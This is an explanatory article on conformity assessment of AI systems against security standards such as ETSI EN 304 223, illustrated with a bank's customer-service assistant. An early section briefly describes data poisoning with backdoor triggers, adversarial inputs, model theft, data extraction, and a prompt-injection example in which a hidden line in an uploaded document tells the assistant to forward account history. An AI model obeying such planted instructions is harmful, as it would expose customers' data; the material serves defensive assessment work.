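# Conformance assessment for AI security standards: how evaluators check an AI system against published requirements

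## What conformance assessment is and what it is applied to

A conformance assessment checks whether something meets a published set of requirements. International standards and EU law call this "conformity assessment". Governments and buyers have long relied on such checks for lifts, toys, medical devices and radio equipment. More recently, standards bodies have started to write security requirements for artificial intelligence. ETSI, a European standards organisation, published one such standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025. Somebody then has to establish whether a given AI system, and the people who build and run it, meet the requirements.

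### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC 17000, a standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The current edition (ISO/IEC, 2020), which both organizations confirmed in September 2025, defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled".

A specified requirement is a need or expectation that someone has stated, for instance in a regulation or a standard. It can be detailed, with a number and a tolerance, or as general as "safe to use", an example from ISO/IEC (2025), a draft guide to setting up assessment schemes. The object is whatever the requirement applies to, which can be a product, a process, a set of data, a design, a person, a company or some combination of these. The vocabulary has no entry for "conformity" on its own, which makes sense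 because an assessor only ever finds that a product meets particular requirements.

Evidence is the information an assessor gathers about whether the object meets a requirement, such as a measurement, a log file, a signed policy or an interview answer. A decision is the conclusion, based on that evidence, that fulfilment of the requirement has or has not been demonstrated. A negative decision can therefore mean either that the product does not meet the requirement or that the evidence is insufficient. A positive decision can be followed by attestation, which means issuing a statement that fulfilment has been demonstrated, such as a certificate, a mark on the product or an entry in a public register. ISO/IEC cautions that such a statement conveys assurance but is not by itself a legal guarantee.

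### Who does what, with a kettle as the example

A safety standard for electric kettles might require that a kettle switch itself off when it boils dry, that it have no dangerously sharp edges, and that the factory check the earth connection of every unit it makes.

*Testing*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reproduces the ISO/IEC definition of testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. To test a kettle's cut-out, for example, a laboratory technician fills the kettle to a set level, lets it boil dry and times the cut-out. Another technician who follows the same procedure should get roughly the same figure.

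An inspector checks the kettle for sharp edges by picking it up, looking at it and making a judgement. The definition in NIST's *Inspection* allows this, since an inspector can check an object against detailed requirements or, where the requirements are general, rely on professional judgement.

The earth connection requirement needs an audit because it concerns what the factory does, and nobody can tell from one kettle whether the factory checked the others. An auditor visits the factory, reads the log, watches the production line and asks the person at the bench what happens to a unit that fails.

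In certification, the next step, an independent body reviews the results, decides whether to certify that model of kettle, and issues a certificate if it does. The phrase "ISO certified" is misleading because ISO doesn't issue certificates and refers companies to outside certification bodies. Accreditation applies to the assessor. An accreditation body attests that the laboratory or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in a specified kind of work.

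Who carries out the check also matters. A manufacturer that tests its own kettle is making a first-party assessment, and its own statement of conformity is called a declaration. The assessment is still first-party if the manufacturer hires a consultant but controls the consultant's work. A hotel chain that tests a few kettles before buying ten thousand is a second party, because it has a user's interest in the product. A third party is independent of the supplier and has no such interest. Any of the three can test, but only a third party can certify. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) lists third-party testing as suitable where the risks of non-compliance are high, or where the supplier or buyer wants to give users extra confidence.

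A scheme is the set of rules that governs these activities. It describes the objects to be assessed, identifies the requirements and provides the method. ISO/IEC points out that scheme writers face a trade-off. Loose rules suit many products but let two assessors do quite different work under the same name. Very detailed rules produce consistent results, but they make the scheme narrow and slow to adopt better methods.

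### Three kinds of requirement

An AI assessment often has more than one object. Suppose a bank runs an assistant that answers customers' questions about their accounts. The assistant uses a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text. A security standard might set requirements for the bank, for how developers built the assistant, and for the assistant itself.

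A requirement on how an organisation is managed could be that the bank shall give staff who work on AI systems regular training in AI security. Checking this takes an audit, because running the assistant would not show whether the bank meets the requirement. The auditor looks at the training material and attendance records, and perhaps asks a few engineers what they would do with a suspicious dataset.

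A requirement on what must happen during the system's life might require the developer to record the source of all training data and check the data before use. A company-wide policy is weak evidence of compliance because it doesn't show that developers followed it for this model. The assessor needs records of this training run that the developer made at the time. If nobody recorded where the data came from, a later examination is unlikely to identify every source.

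A requirement can concern a property of the finished system, such as that the assistant shall not disclose one customer's account details to another. Good records can't establish that the system meets this requirement, so someone has to log in as one customer and try various tricks to get at another's account. The assessor may also examine the design, because an assistant that can't access other customers' accounts while serving this one is much less likely to disclose their details than an assistant that has access and is instructed not to disclose them.

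The EU's AI Act makes a similar division. In the self-assessment procedure reproduced by Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025), a provider checks its quality management system, examines the technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the essential requirements, and checks that its development process and later monitoring are consistent with that documentation.

Experience with medical software suggests that testing a system directly is not enough on its own. Under the older EU medical-device rules, assessors expected software makers to submit their whole quality system for assessment, according to *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Checks on the product alone gave too little assurance because nobody can test software exhaustively. The newer rules no longer make this route mandatory,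 but CEN-CENELEC knows of no maker of software devices that has chosen the alternatives.

That is decent evidence that assessors need to look at process, but weaker evidence that process is enough. A sound process makes a secure system more likely, but a bank with excellent training and tidy records can still release an assistant that leaks information. An assistant can also pass every test despite a flaw from its training data that none of the tests triggered.

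### The attacks in question

AI systems are software, so they face all the usual security problems, such as stolen passwords and unpatched servers. Standards for AI security add requirements for defending against attacks that exploit how models learn and respond.

Data poisoning happens before the system is in use. The attacker adds malicious data to the training data to change how the model behaves. The aim may be to make the model worse in general, or to plant a backdoor that leaves the model behaving normally until a certain word or image appears. A backdoor is hard to detect for a tester who doesn't know the trigger, which is one reason for requirements about where data came from.

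An adversarial input is one that an attacker has crafted to make a trained model make a mistake. In the classic cases, small changes to an image's pixels, which a person might not notice, cause the model to misclassify the image. Stickers on a road sign can have a similar effect on a system that reads signs.

Prompt injection is the corresponding problem for systems that take instructions in ordinary language. The attacker places instructions in the model's input that make it act against its operator's intent, either by typing them directly or by hiding them in content the model will read later. If the bank's assistant can open attachments, an attacker might add a line to a customer's document instructing it to forward the account history to an outside address. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the attacker's text as one stretch of text, and has no fully reliable way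 to tell which to follow. The damage depends on what the system can do, and can be greater if the assistant can transfer money than if it can only answer questions.

Model theft means obtaining a copy of a model without permission. An attacker may steal the file of learned numbers, known as weights, or send the model many questions and train an imitation on the answers. Securing the servers helps prevent theft of the weights but does little to prevent imitation, so an assessor would check access controls for the former and limits on use for the latter.

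Models sometimes memorise passages of their training data word for word. In a training data extraction attack, someone uses a suitable prompt to recover those passages. If the bank trained its assistant on old customer emails, a stranger might recover a customer's name and account number without access to the bank's database.

### Why AI is harder to assess than ordinary software

An engineer can point to the part of the kettle that cuts the power. A programmer can usually point to the lines of code that carry out a rule in ordinary software, and a reviewer can read them. A trained model's behaviour comes from millions or billions of weights that nobody wrote by hand. It has no line of code for a rule such as "do not reveal account details", so an assessor mostly has to infer what the model will do from how it has behaved so far.

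An AI system also may not repeat its past behavior. Language models commonly pick each next word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose an attack succeeds in one of every hundred independent attempts on average. A tester who tries it ten times has about a 90% chance of seeing no success, and may well record that the system resisted the attack.

A language model also has too many possible inputs to test them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, it can receive about 10^94 different prompts that are twenty pieces long. Ordinary software has too many inputs to test as well, as the medical example shows, but a tester can often group them. If the code treats all amounts under 1,000 euros alike, testing a few of them is enough. Such groups are much less dependable for a language model, because it can treat two prompts differently even when they mean the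 same to a person, and an attacker can search for the wording that works.

This makes it harder to generalize from test results. ISO/IEC notes that test results concern only the items tested, while the final statement can cover the entire object. An evaluator can reasonably generalize from three kettles to a production run if the factory makes them all alike. It is much riskier to infer from a few thousand prompts how an AI system will respond to everything an attacker might type.

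Finally, the assistant's parts change. The bank may rent its model from a supplier who updates it, and the bank's staff will change the assistant's instructions, the documents it consults and the tools it can use. Any of these changes can affect how the assistant responds to an attack, even if the bank hasn't changed its own code.

A December 2024 CEN-CENELEC report examines how well existing assessment methods fit AI. It covers software engineering, data quality and engineering processes, and it uses a five-level arrangement that accreditation bodies already apply to their standards. Level 5 contains the requirements on the object being assessed, such as an AI system or the company behind it. Levels 4, 3 and 2 cover assessors and their work, and level 1 contains the requirements on the bodies that accredit them. An assessment therefore needs more than a good standard for AI systems. One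 of the report's level 4 examples, a standard for bodies that audit AI management systems, was still a draft when the report came out.

CEN-CENELEC singles out one of the gaps, the difficulty of putting terms and definitions into practice. ISO/IEC advises standards writers to express requirements as outcomes, with limiting values and tolerances where these apply. A requirement that a system switch off within a set number of seconds easily follows this advice, but a requirement that it resist prompt injection does not, at least until someone decides which attacks count, how many attempts the attacker gets and what success rate is tolerable.

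By September 2024, before the report came out, the committee that wrote it had adopted a proposal for a full standard on an AI conformity assessment framework, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). AESIA still listed that framework as under development in December 2025.

### The steps in order

An assessment starts with selection, in which the assessor plans the work, specifies the object and the requirements, and chooses any samples. Testers, inspectors and auditors then gather the evidence, a stage called determination. A reviewer considers whether that work was suitable and sufficient, and someone decides whether it demonstrates that the object meets the requirements. If it does, the responsible body issues a statement saying so. If the object can change or the statement needs to stay valid for a long time, the assessor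 repeats some or all of the checks at intervals, which the vocabulary calls surveillance.

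## The security requirements and the separate guidance for assessing them

EN 304 223, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), is a sixteen-page document that lists what organisations have to do to keep an AI system secure. It contains no test procedures or pass criteria. A companion document, TS 104 216, covers how to check a system. This separation makes it harder to say what counts as meeting the standard.

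### From a British code to a European standard

ETSI TS 104 223 began as a voluntary Code of Practice on AI cyber security from the UK government, which consulted on it internationally in 2024. ETSI's committee on securing AI worked from that consultation, according to slides by its chair, Cadzow (2025), and ETSI published the result as a technical specification in April 2025. According to WiredGov, a British public-sector news site, the specification is also based on the guidelines for secure AI development from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US agency CISA.

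ETSI can approve a technical specification by itself, but a European Standard has to go through the national standards bodies, which had from 8 September to 8 December 2025 to comment and vote on this one. ETSI adopted it on 8 December and gave the national bodies until 30 September 2026 to make it a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standards. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), took effect on 31 December, and its catalogue entry lists no EU directive or regulation that the standard supports.

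The vote does not seem to have changed the structure. UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI* reported 13 principles and 72 trackable items in the April specification, and the December standard has the same numbers. The definition of end-users still refers to expectations in "the voluntary Code", a phrase left over from the British original. The UK government plans to update its Code to match the European text, according to WiredGov.

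### What the 72 provisions contain

ETSI organised the standard into five phases of a system's life: secure design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. The phases contain 13 principles, which are divided into 51 main provisions and 21 sub-provisions. Each has a number based on its clause. Provision 5.2.5-2.1, for instance, is the first sub-provision of the second provision in clause 5.2.5.

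ETSI's drafting rules use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. An organisation can ignore a recommendation and still conform. The text contains 49 requirements and 23 recommendations, classifying each provision by its main verb.

| Phase | Principle | Provisions | Mainly "shall" | Mainly "should" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Awareness of threats | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Design | 2. Design for security | 9 | 8 | 1 |
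| Design | 3. Threats and risk management | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Design | 4. Human responsibility | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Development | 5. Identifying and protecting assets | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Development | 6. Infrastructure | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Development | 7. Supply chain | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Development | 8. Documentation | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Development | 9. Testing and evaluation | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Deployment | 10. Communication with users | 5 | 4 | 1 |
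| Maintenance | 11. Updates and patches | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitoring behaviour | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| End of life | 13. Disposal of data and models | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 72 | 49 | 23 |

Design and development account for 57 of the 72 provisions. Maintenance is the only phase in which recommendations outnumber requirements, by five to three.

The principles on human responsibility, testing and monitoring contain 11 of the 23 recommendations but only 4 of the 49 requirements. This is odd, because they are the principles most concerned with how the system behaves and whether anyone is watching it. Under principle 12, for example, a system operator shall log what the system and its users do (5.4.2-1) and should analyse those logs for anomalies and breaches (5.4.2-2). The bank from the earlier example could therefore meet the logging requirement by keeping complete logs of its assistant's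 conversations, even if it never read them.

Developers shall make sure that the models and systems they release have been tested as part of a security assessment process (5.2.5-1), and operators shall test before they deploy (5.2.5-2). Neither provision specifies which attacks to try or how many successful attacks are too many. Using independent security testers with relevant skills (5.2.5-2.1) and sharing the findings with the operator (5.2.5-3) are only recommended, so a developer can conform even if its own engineers do all the testing and it doesn't share the findings.

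Four of the 49 requirements also contain a "should", and an assessor has to take them apart:

- Developers and operators shall analyse threats and manage risks, while their threat modelling should cover attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning (5.1.3-1).
- Developers shall tell operators about threats they can't resolve, and operators shall tell end-users. The message should include detailed descriptions and recommended actions (5.1.3-2).
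- Developers shall keep an audit trail of the system's design and should make the documentation available to operators (5.2.4-1).
- A developer or operator that works with an external provider shall carry out due diligence and should ensure that the provider adheres to the standard (5.1.2-7).

The last of these matters to a bank that rents its model, because the bank can conform even if its supplier doesn't, as long as it looked into the supplier first. Read strictly, the first could let a developer meet the "shall" with a threat analysis that never mentions data poisoning, although an assessor might reasonably answer that a developer who leaves out the threats specific to AI hasn't analysed the threats to an AI system.

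### Which document does what

ETSI covers the subject in three documents. The European Standard contains the requirements. Its introduction refers readers to ETSI's technical report TR 104 128, *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), for implementation examples and information about the AI lifecycle. The introduction also describes TS 104 216, "Conformance assessment for AI", as guidance on how to evaluate and validate systems against the provisions.

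Implementers and assessors need different kinds of help. Provision 5.2.4-1.2, for example, requires developers to release cryptographic hashes for model components they make available to others. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that recipients can recalculate to check whether anyone has altered the file. A developer might want an example of how to generate and publish the hashes, while an assessor needs to know whether to recalculate all of them or a sample, and what to conclude if one doesn't match.

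In a presentation of its deliverables, ETSI classes specifications as normative and reports as informative, and expects only specifications to use binding verbs. As a specification, TS 104 216 can therefore contain "shall" statements, which would bind anyone who claims to follow it. But the European Standard, EN 304 223, has no normative references. It lists both companion documents as informative references, which ETSI says "are not required for conformance". An assessor can therefore make a valid finding that a system conforms to EN 304 223 without using TS 104 216.

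For some time after the standard came out in December 2025, assessors had to work without its separate assessment specification, TS 104 216. The standard describes that document in the present tense, as if it existed, but in a January 2026 notice on WiredGov the trade association techUK said the conformity assessment was still in development. No published version has surfaced since, although the committee may have finished its work, so the specification's methods and any test cases or pass criteria are unknown for now. ETSI's earlier assessment specification for consumer connected devices, TS 103 701, is a precedent for publishing the assessment guidance separately, but a poor basis for guessing what the AI document will contain.

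### Who settles an unclear provision

Some provisions need interpretation before anyone can check them. Under 5.5.1-1, a developer or operator that decides "to transfer or share ownership" of training data or a model shall involve the data custodians, who control permissions for the data, and "securely dispose of these assets". This makes sense if the bank sells its fraud-detection model and wipes its own copies. But if the bank shares ownership with a sister company, the provision, read literally, requires it to destroy a model it has just agreed to co-own. ETSI presumably didn't intend that, but the intended meaning isn't clear from the text.

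A more important example is 5.1.2-2, which requires developers and operators to ensure that AI systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks". Systems can't reasonably be expected to withstand every attack, and ETSI acknowledges in 5.1.3-4 that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite controls. So the provision must mean some lesser degree of resistance, but the standard doesn't specify what degree an assessor should require.

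The standard doesn't name a body to rule on disputed readings. Readers can send ETSI comments about errors, and the committee can change the wording in a later edition, but a bank that wants a certificate this year can't wait that long. In practice, the assessor decides first. If the assessment belongs to a scheme, the scheme's owner can overrule the assessor or publish a ruling for everyone. If a buyer has written the standard into a contract, the buyer and supplier can agree on a reading. If they can't agree, a court may have to decide.

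TS 104 216 would carry weight in such a dispute because it comes from ETSI's own committee. A supplier could still defend a different reading and cite ETSI's statement that the document isn't necessary for conformance. A supplier that assesses itself can choose the reading that suits it and may never have to justify that choice.

ETSI also notes that some provisions for developers are "less applicable" to systems that involve open-source models, but it doesn't list which ones. It refers readers to TR 104 128 for more about different types of system. An assessor of such a system therefore has to decide whether a "shall" provision applies at all, with help from a non-binding report. I think this is a larger gap than any ambiguous verb, because it affects how many requirements the developer has to meet.

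### Whether guidance can change a requirement

The assessment guide, TS 104 216, can't formally change whether a developer conforms to EN 304 223, because that depends on whether the developer meets the provisions of EN 304 223 itself. But an assessor with a deadline will tend to check what the guide lists and skip what it leaves out, and over time suppliers will prepare for the checks in the guide.

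If a guide listed a test report from an outside firm as the expected evidence for 5.2.5-1, a developer with a thorough in-house test programme would fail. The recommendation to use independent testers would then have become a requirement without any national vote. A guide could also weaken the standard by letting assessors settle 5.1.2-2 from design documents alone, since an assistant that reveals account details to a stranger who uses a clever prompt could then pass.

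One way to tell whether guidance interprets a provision or changes it is to compare its check with the provision's sensible readings. The guide has added to the requirement if a system can satisfy every sensible reading and still fail the check, and has removed part of it if a system can fail every reading and still pass. Most guidance will only pick one of several sensible readings. Under 5.2.3-3, for example, developers and operators shall re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use. That could mean every evaluation the supplier ran, only the security ones, or a sample. A guide that requires only a sample doesn't contradict the standard, but it makes the requirement much easier to meet.

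A buyer or scheme owner can also make the guidance binding openly, by requiring conformance to both documents. A supplier that departs from the guidance then fails the scheme, even though it may still conform to the standard. This seems fair as long as the certificate lists both documents.

A further ETSI document, TR 104 159, adds nothing to the conditions for conformance with EN 304 223, because it is a technical report, which ETSI classes as informative. However, ETSI's release of 14 January 2026 presented it as a source of more prescriptive specifications for generative AI (ETSI, 2026), so a procurement officer who reads the release may well assume that conformance requires following it.

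### Whether two assessors can both be right

Imagine that two assessors test the bank's assistant against the provision on withstanding attacks. Each makes 400 attempts to extract another customer's details and succeeds 6 times, a rate of 1.5%. One assessor tolerates at most 1% and fails the assistant, while the other tolerates 2% and passes it. Neither has made a mistake, because the standard sets no limit and both limits are defensible, but they have in effect applied two different requirements under the same provision number.

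The case is different if the two assessors agree on what the provision means. Suppose both take it to mean that the assistant must never disclose another customer's details. One reads the design documents and concludes that the assistant can't reach other customers' accounts. The other logs in and obtains another customer's balance from the assistant. The first assessor is then wrong about the assistant, however careful the reading was. If the second assessor had found nothing but judged 400 attempts too few to demonstrate fulfilment, the two decisions could be consistent, since a negative decision may only mean that the evidence was insufficient.

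ETSI already has another assessment method in which thresholds vary by design. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* (2026) describes TS 104 008, a specification for continuous auditing. An organisation first combines the requirements that apply to its system from legislation, standards, customer contracts and its own policies into a single specification. It then works out the risks, chooses metrics and ways to measure them, and derives thresholds. Software compares incoming evidence, such as logs and test results, with those thresholds and updates the system's conformity status.

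Two banks with identical assistants could follow this method correctly and arrive at different thresholds, because they have different customers and contracts. The method also allows outside auditors to examine the reports and evidence. An auditor who checks only whether the results stay within the bank's thresholds learns whether the bank met its own interpretation of the requirement, but can't use that finding to compare it with other banks. More methods may follow, since an ETSI flyer for a separate working group on testing lists methods for certifying and assessing AI systems among the group's tasks.

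### NIST's arrangement

NIST instead divides the work between two catalogues. SP 800-53 contains general security and privacy controls for information systems, and SP 800-53A contains the procedures for assessing them. NIST uses overlays to fit the controls to a particular technology. Its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, enhancements and supplemental guidance that results from tailoring a baseline. Overlay writers start from a standard selection of controls, remove those that don't fit, add others, and explain how the rest apply.

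Many controls in SP 800-53 contain explicit blanks. The control on failed logins, for instance, requires the organisation to limit consecutive invalid attempts to a number it defines itself. An overlay can set that number for everyone who uses the overlay. An explicit blank leaves as much discretion as a vague verb, but it is visible, so an assessor can ask who filled it in and why. The word "withstand" in EN 304 223 leaves the same kind of blank without marking it.

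ETSI has no equivalent of the overlay in EN 304 223. The same 72 provisions cover a program that sorts photographs and an agent that can move money. NIST proposes five overlays for different situations:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single AI agent
- using several agents together
- security controls for AI developers

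The bank's assistant would probably fall under the first, and under the third once the bank lets it carry out transfers.

None of the five seems to exist yet as a full draft. NIST released a concept paper on 14 August 2025 and planned to publish a public draft of the first overlay in fiscal year 2026, as Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025) reported. On 8 January 2026, it released an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI as a discussion draft and asked for initial feedback by 13 February. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025), as updated on 20 October 2026, still lists only the concept paper and the outline. The fiscal year ended on 30 September, so NIST appears to have missed its target.

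The update renamed the project from COSAiS (Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems) to COSIS (Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems), because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The use cases still concern assistants, predictive models and agents. NIST has not changed its earlier documents, so people searching for the drafts will need the old name.

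Assessors who use NIST's catalogues have established procedures for general security controls, but no finished version for AI. EN 304 223 contains requirements written for AI but, as far as is known, ETSI has not published a procedure for checking them.

### One document or several

The best reason to keep assessment methods out of a standard is that standards take a long time to produce and adopt. ETSI took eight months to turn the April 2025 specification into a European Standard with the same number of provisions, and the national bodies then had almost ten more months to adopt it. A list of attacks written in April 2025 would have been well over a year old by the end of that process. ETSI can revise a technical specification without another round of national votes, so a separate guide might keep up with new attacks.

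Keeping the requirements separate from the assessment guidance also suits a standard with many kinds of user. The AI Standards Hub, which held a consultation session on the draft, expected organisations to refer to the standard in internal policies, supplier requirements and procurement. A small firm that wants a checklist for its engineers doesn't much need detailed test procedures. A test procedure written for a language model also may not apply to a system that sorts photos.

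However, people who write requirements without also writing the tests can leave the requirements vague. Anyone who had to draft a test for "withstand adversarial AI attacks" would have quickly found that the provision sets no limits to test against. TS 104 216 can supply the missing limits, but it can't change the standard, and nobody has to follow it. If assessors follow it anyway, they will be using limits that have had less scrutiny than the standard itself.

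The documents can also diverge. TR 104 128 dates from May 2025, seven months before the standard it now accompanies. The reference to TS 104 216 has no date or version, which under ETSI's rules means it refers to the latest version. Two assessors who follow the guide a year apart may therefore use different texts.

ETSI's specification on deepfakes, TS 104 275, builds on EN 304 223 and puts safeguards, test scenarios and pass/fail criteria in one document, according to Biometric Update's *ETSI releases specification to help mitigate AI deepfake risk*. Common criteria are easier to write for one kind of harm from one family of systems than for every AI system on the market. The European draft on AI cybersecurity, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, is also meant to include objective criteria for deciding whether a measure is adequate.

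These examples suggest a different division between the standard and its guidance. Attack techniques and test procedures go out of date quickly and belong in a document that ETSI can revise quickly. The level of protection needed should go through the same public comment and vote as the rest of the standard, because it determines what the requirement is. A single figure wouldn't suit every system, but the standard could require the operator to set one, justify it and disclose it, much as NIST's blanks do. Until it has such a rule, a claim of conformance to EN 304 223 means little to a buyer unless it comes with the assessor's method, the version of any guidance, and the thresholds the assessor applied.

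## Defining the system, version and parties under assessment

Before checking any provision, an assessor has to write down what the verdict will cover. For the bank's assistant, this scope statement lists the components inside and outside the assessment, the exact version of each, and the organisation whose duties the assessor is checking. Two assessors who read every provision the same way can still reach different verdicts if only one includes the tool that transfers money.

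### Drawing the boundary

When a customer types a question into the bank's app, the bank's software adds a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) and searches the bank's help pages and the customer's uploaded documents for relevant passages. It sends the question, instructions and passages to a language model on another firm's servers. The model returns either an answer or a request for the software to use a tool, such as one that looks up a balance. A filter checks the answer before the customer sees it.

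The assessment could therefore cover the model, the bank's application, the data pipeline that supplies the documents, the hosting platforms, the connected tools, and the staff and procedures around them. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, groups the AI supply chain into computing capacity, models and software libraries, and data. Each group has its own suppliers, though some firms supply more than one.

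An assessor can set the scope by starting from an outcome the standard is meant to prevent and tracing it back through the system. If a bank's assistant reveals another customer's balance, the model got that figure from the lookup tool, the tool fetched it under some login, and the text that prompted the request came from the user or a document. All of these belong in scope. The bank's payroll software is on none of these paths, so it can be left out. ETSI's standard helps because it requires developers, operators and data custodians to keep an inventory of their assets and the connections between them (5.2.1-1). The assessor should compare the inventory with the live configuration, since a tool missing from the inventory would otherwise be missing from the scope.

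If the assessor can't examine something on the path, the scope statement should list what the assessor assumes about it, such as that the model supplier keeps different customers' prompts apart.

Published standards differ in how much infrastructure they cover. EN 304 223 devotes a principle to infrastructure, whereas the May 2026 draft of prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, leaves conventional infrastructure to other standards. SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases standard on Securing AI computing platforms* (2026) reports that ETSI has since issued a separate specification, TS 104 033, for the platforms used to train and run models.

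ETSI's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2021), the assessment method for connected devices, offers a possible compromise. It covers the device, its relation to associated services and the relevant processes. For the bank, the assessment would include the connection to the model supplier, along with the access keys and the data the bank sends, but exclude the supplier's data centre.

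A bank that wants to pass has a reason to prefer a narrow scope. If it excludes uploaded documents, evaluators won't test them for hidden instructions. This exclusion is acceptable only if the certificate covers an assistant without document upload and the bank runs it that way.

### Why a verdict on the model doesn't carry over

*Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), a report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, argues for assessing whole systems. The proposed Act set a cybersecurity requirement for high-risk AI systems. A model is an essential component of such a system but isn't a system by itself, so the requirement applies to the whole system and not directly to its parts. A provider therefore has to assess the risks of the whole design, and can compensate for a model's weaknesses with measures elsewhere in the system. The report concedes that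 such measures won't always work, and that some high-risk systems based on emerging technology may be unable to comply at all.

The final Act kept the requirement for high-risk systems in Article 15 and set separate cybersecurity duties in Article 55 for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) analyses the two sets of duties separately. A model provider could meet Article 55 while a high-risk system built on its model fails Article 15.

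The same gap exists outside the Act. Suppose the supplier tests its model by typing attacks into a chat window, and the model resists nearly all of them. The bank then connects the model to customers' documents and accounts. An attacker can now hide instructions in a document, and a successful attack can expose account data. The supplier's chat tests provide little evidence of whether the model would resist this attack.

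A good result for the bank's assistant doesn't show that the model is secure either. The assistant may pass because its lookup tool can only open the account of the customer who is logged in. Another bank could use the same model with a tool that opens any account, and that assistant might leak other customers' data.

An assessor has to test the model and filter together, because multiplying their separate results can give the wrong failure rate for the system. Suppose the model obeys 5% of a tester's attack prompts and the filter misses 10% of the same prompts. If the failures were unrelated, 0.5% of the prompts would get past both. But the actual share could be anywhere from 0% to 5%, and an attacker will look for wordings that defeat both.

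### Which party has which duties

ETSI defines five groups of stakeholders:

- Developers create or adapt an AI model or system.
- System operators embed, deploy or maintain one, including as a service for other firms.
- Data custodians control permissions for the data and its integrity, or set the policies for its use.
- End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system.
- Affected entities are people and technologies that the system may affect without their using it, although ETSI's definition, which says "not directly affected", is hard to follow.

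One organisation can have several roles. The bank didn't train the model, but it wrote the system prompt, connected the tools and assembled the assistant. It has created an AI system, so it is the assistant's developer as well as its operator. The model supplier is the model's developer, and arguably also an operator because it runs the model on its own servers. A "developers shall" provision can therefore apply to both firms, each for the part it made.

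Most of the thirteen principles have a line naming the groups they primarily apply to. Eight name developers and operators, three others add data custodians, and the principle on documentation names only developers. The principle on communication with users has no such line. An assessor shouldn't allocate duties from these lines alone, because provision 5.1.2-5 puts a duty on data custodians under a principle that doesn't name them, and 5.2.1-4 requires even end-users to protect sensitive data. The assessor can check whether the bank's employees meet that requirement but can hardly check its customers.

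Other bodies divide the work in similar ways. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes one set of guidance for firms that build applications (*Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers*) and another for firms that supply models (*Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers*). *Secure AI Adoption* (2026), from Ireland's cyber security centre (NCSC-IE), distinguishes a department that switches on a browser-based assistant from one that builds a public chatbot. In ETSI's terms, the first department would mainly be an operator, while the second would also be a developer.

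### The customer-service assistant as an example

ETSI's implementation guide describes a scenario similar to the bank's, in which an organisation builds a chatbot on an outside provider's language model, accessed through an API (a connection between programs). The table covers the case where the bank hasn't trained the model further.

| Provision | Duty | Falls on | What the bank can show by itself | What it needs from the supplier |
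|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-4 | Assess the risks of external components | Bank | Its risk assessment | Model documentation and known weaknesses |
| 5.1.2-7 | Carry out due diligence on external providers | Bank | Its questions and conclusions | Answers, audit reports, certificates |
| 5.2.3-3 | Re-run evaluations on released models | Bank | Its own tests through the API | Test prompts, scoring method, a fixed version |
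| 5.1.2-6 | Limit the system's permissions | Bank | Tool and account settings | Nothing |
| 5.2.5-1 | Test before release | Supplier for the model, bank for the assistant | Tests of the assistant | Test report on the model |
| 5.2.4-2 | Document public training data | Supplier | Nothing | Sources and use of the data |
| 5.2.1-4.2 | Protect confidential model weights | Supplier | Nothing | Evidence about its servers |
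| 5.3.1-1 | Tell users how their data is used | Bank, with the supplier's help | Its notice to customers | Whether it stores prompts or trains on them |

The first two provisions overlap, but one covers the component and the other covers the firm that supplies it, since a company can supply a well-tested model and still protect its customers' data poorly. The component check has to be "in line with their existing software development processes", so a bank with minimal processes may not have to check much.

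Re-running evaluations is harder. If the supplier publishes a score without the prompts or the scoring method, the bank can run similar tests but can't repeat the supplier's. The bank should get permission before testing, because the supplier might mistake several hundred attack prompts for abuse and block the account.

The bank can't produce evidence on the supplier's training data or how the supplier protects its weights. The standard requires developers to tell operators about security updates and unresolved threats, but not to share design documents or test findings. A supplier that has never claimed conformance may provide none of this information unless the contract requires it. ETSI recommends that contracts with cloud operators support compliance (5.2.2-6), and that operators get assurance that outside firms can deal with the risks assigned to them (5.1.3-3). A large bank can probably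 negotiate such terms, but a small shop will have to rely on what the supplier publishes.

The bank therefore has to decide whether to claim that it has met its own duties, with the supplier's duties out of scope, or that somebody has met every provision relevant to the assistant. The second claim requires the supplier's evidence. The first is much easier to support, but a customer who sees "conforms to EN 304 223" may well assume the second.

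### Fixing the version

The assessor also needs a record precise enough for someone else to tell whether the assistant in use is the one that passed. CEN-CENELEC's draft defines "configuration" as the parameters, system prompts, execution settings and integration settings that influence a model's behaviour. For the bank, the record should contain:

- the model's identifier and settings, including how much randomness it uses in choosing words
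- the full system prompt
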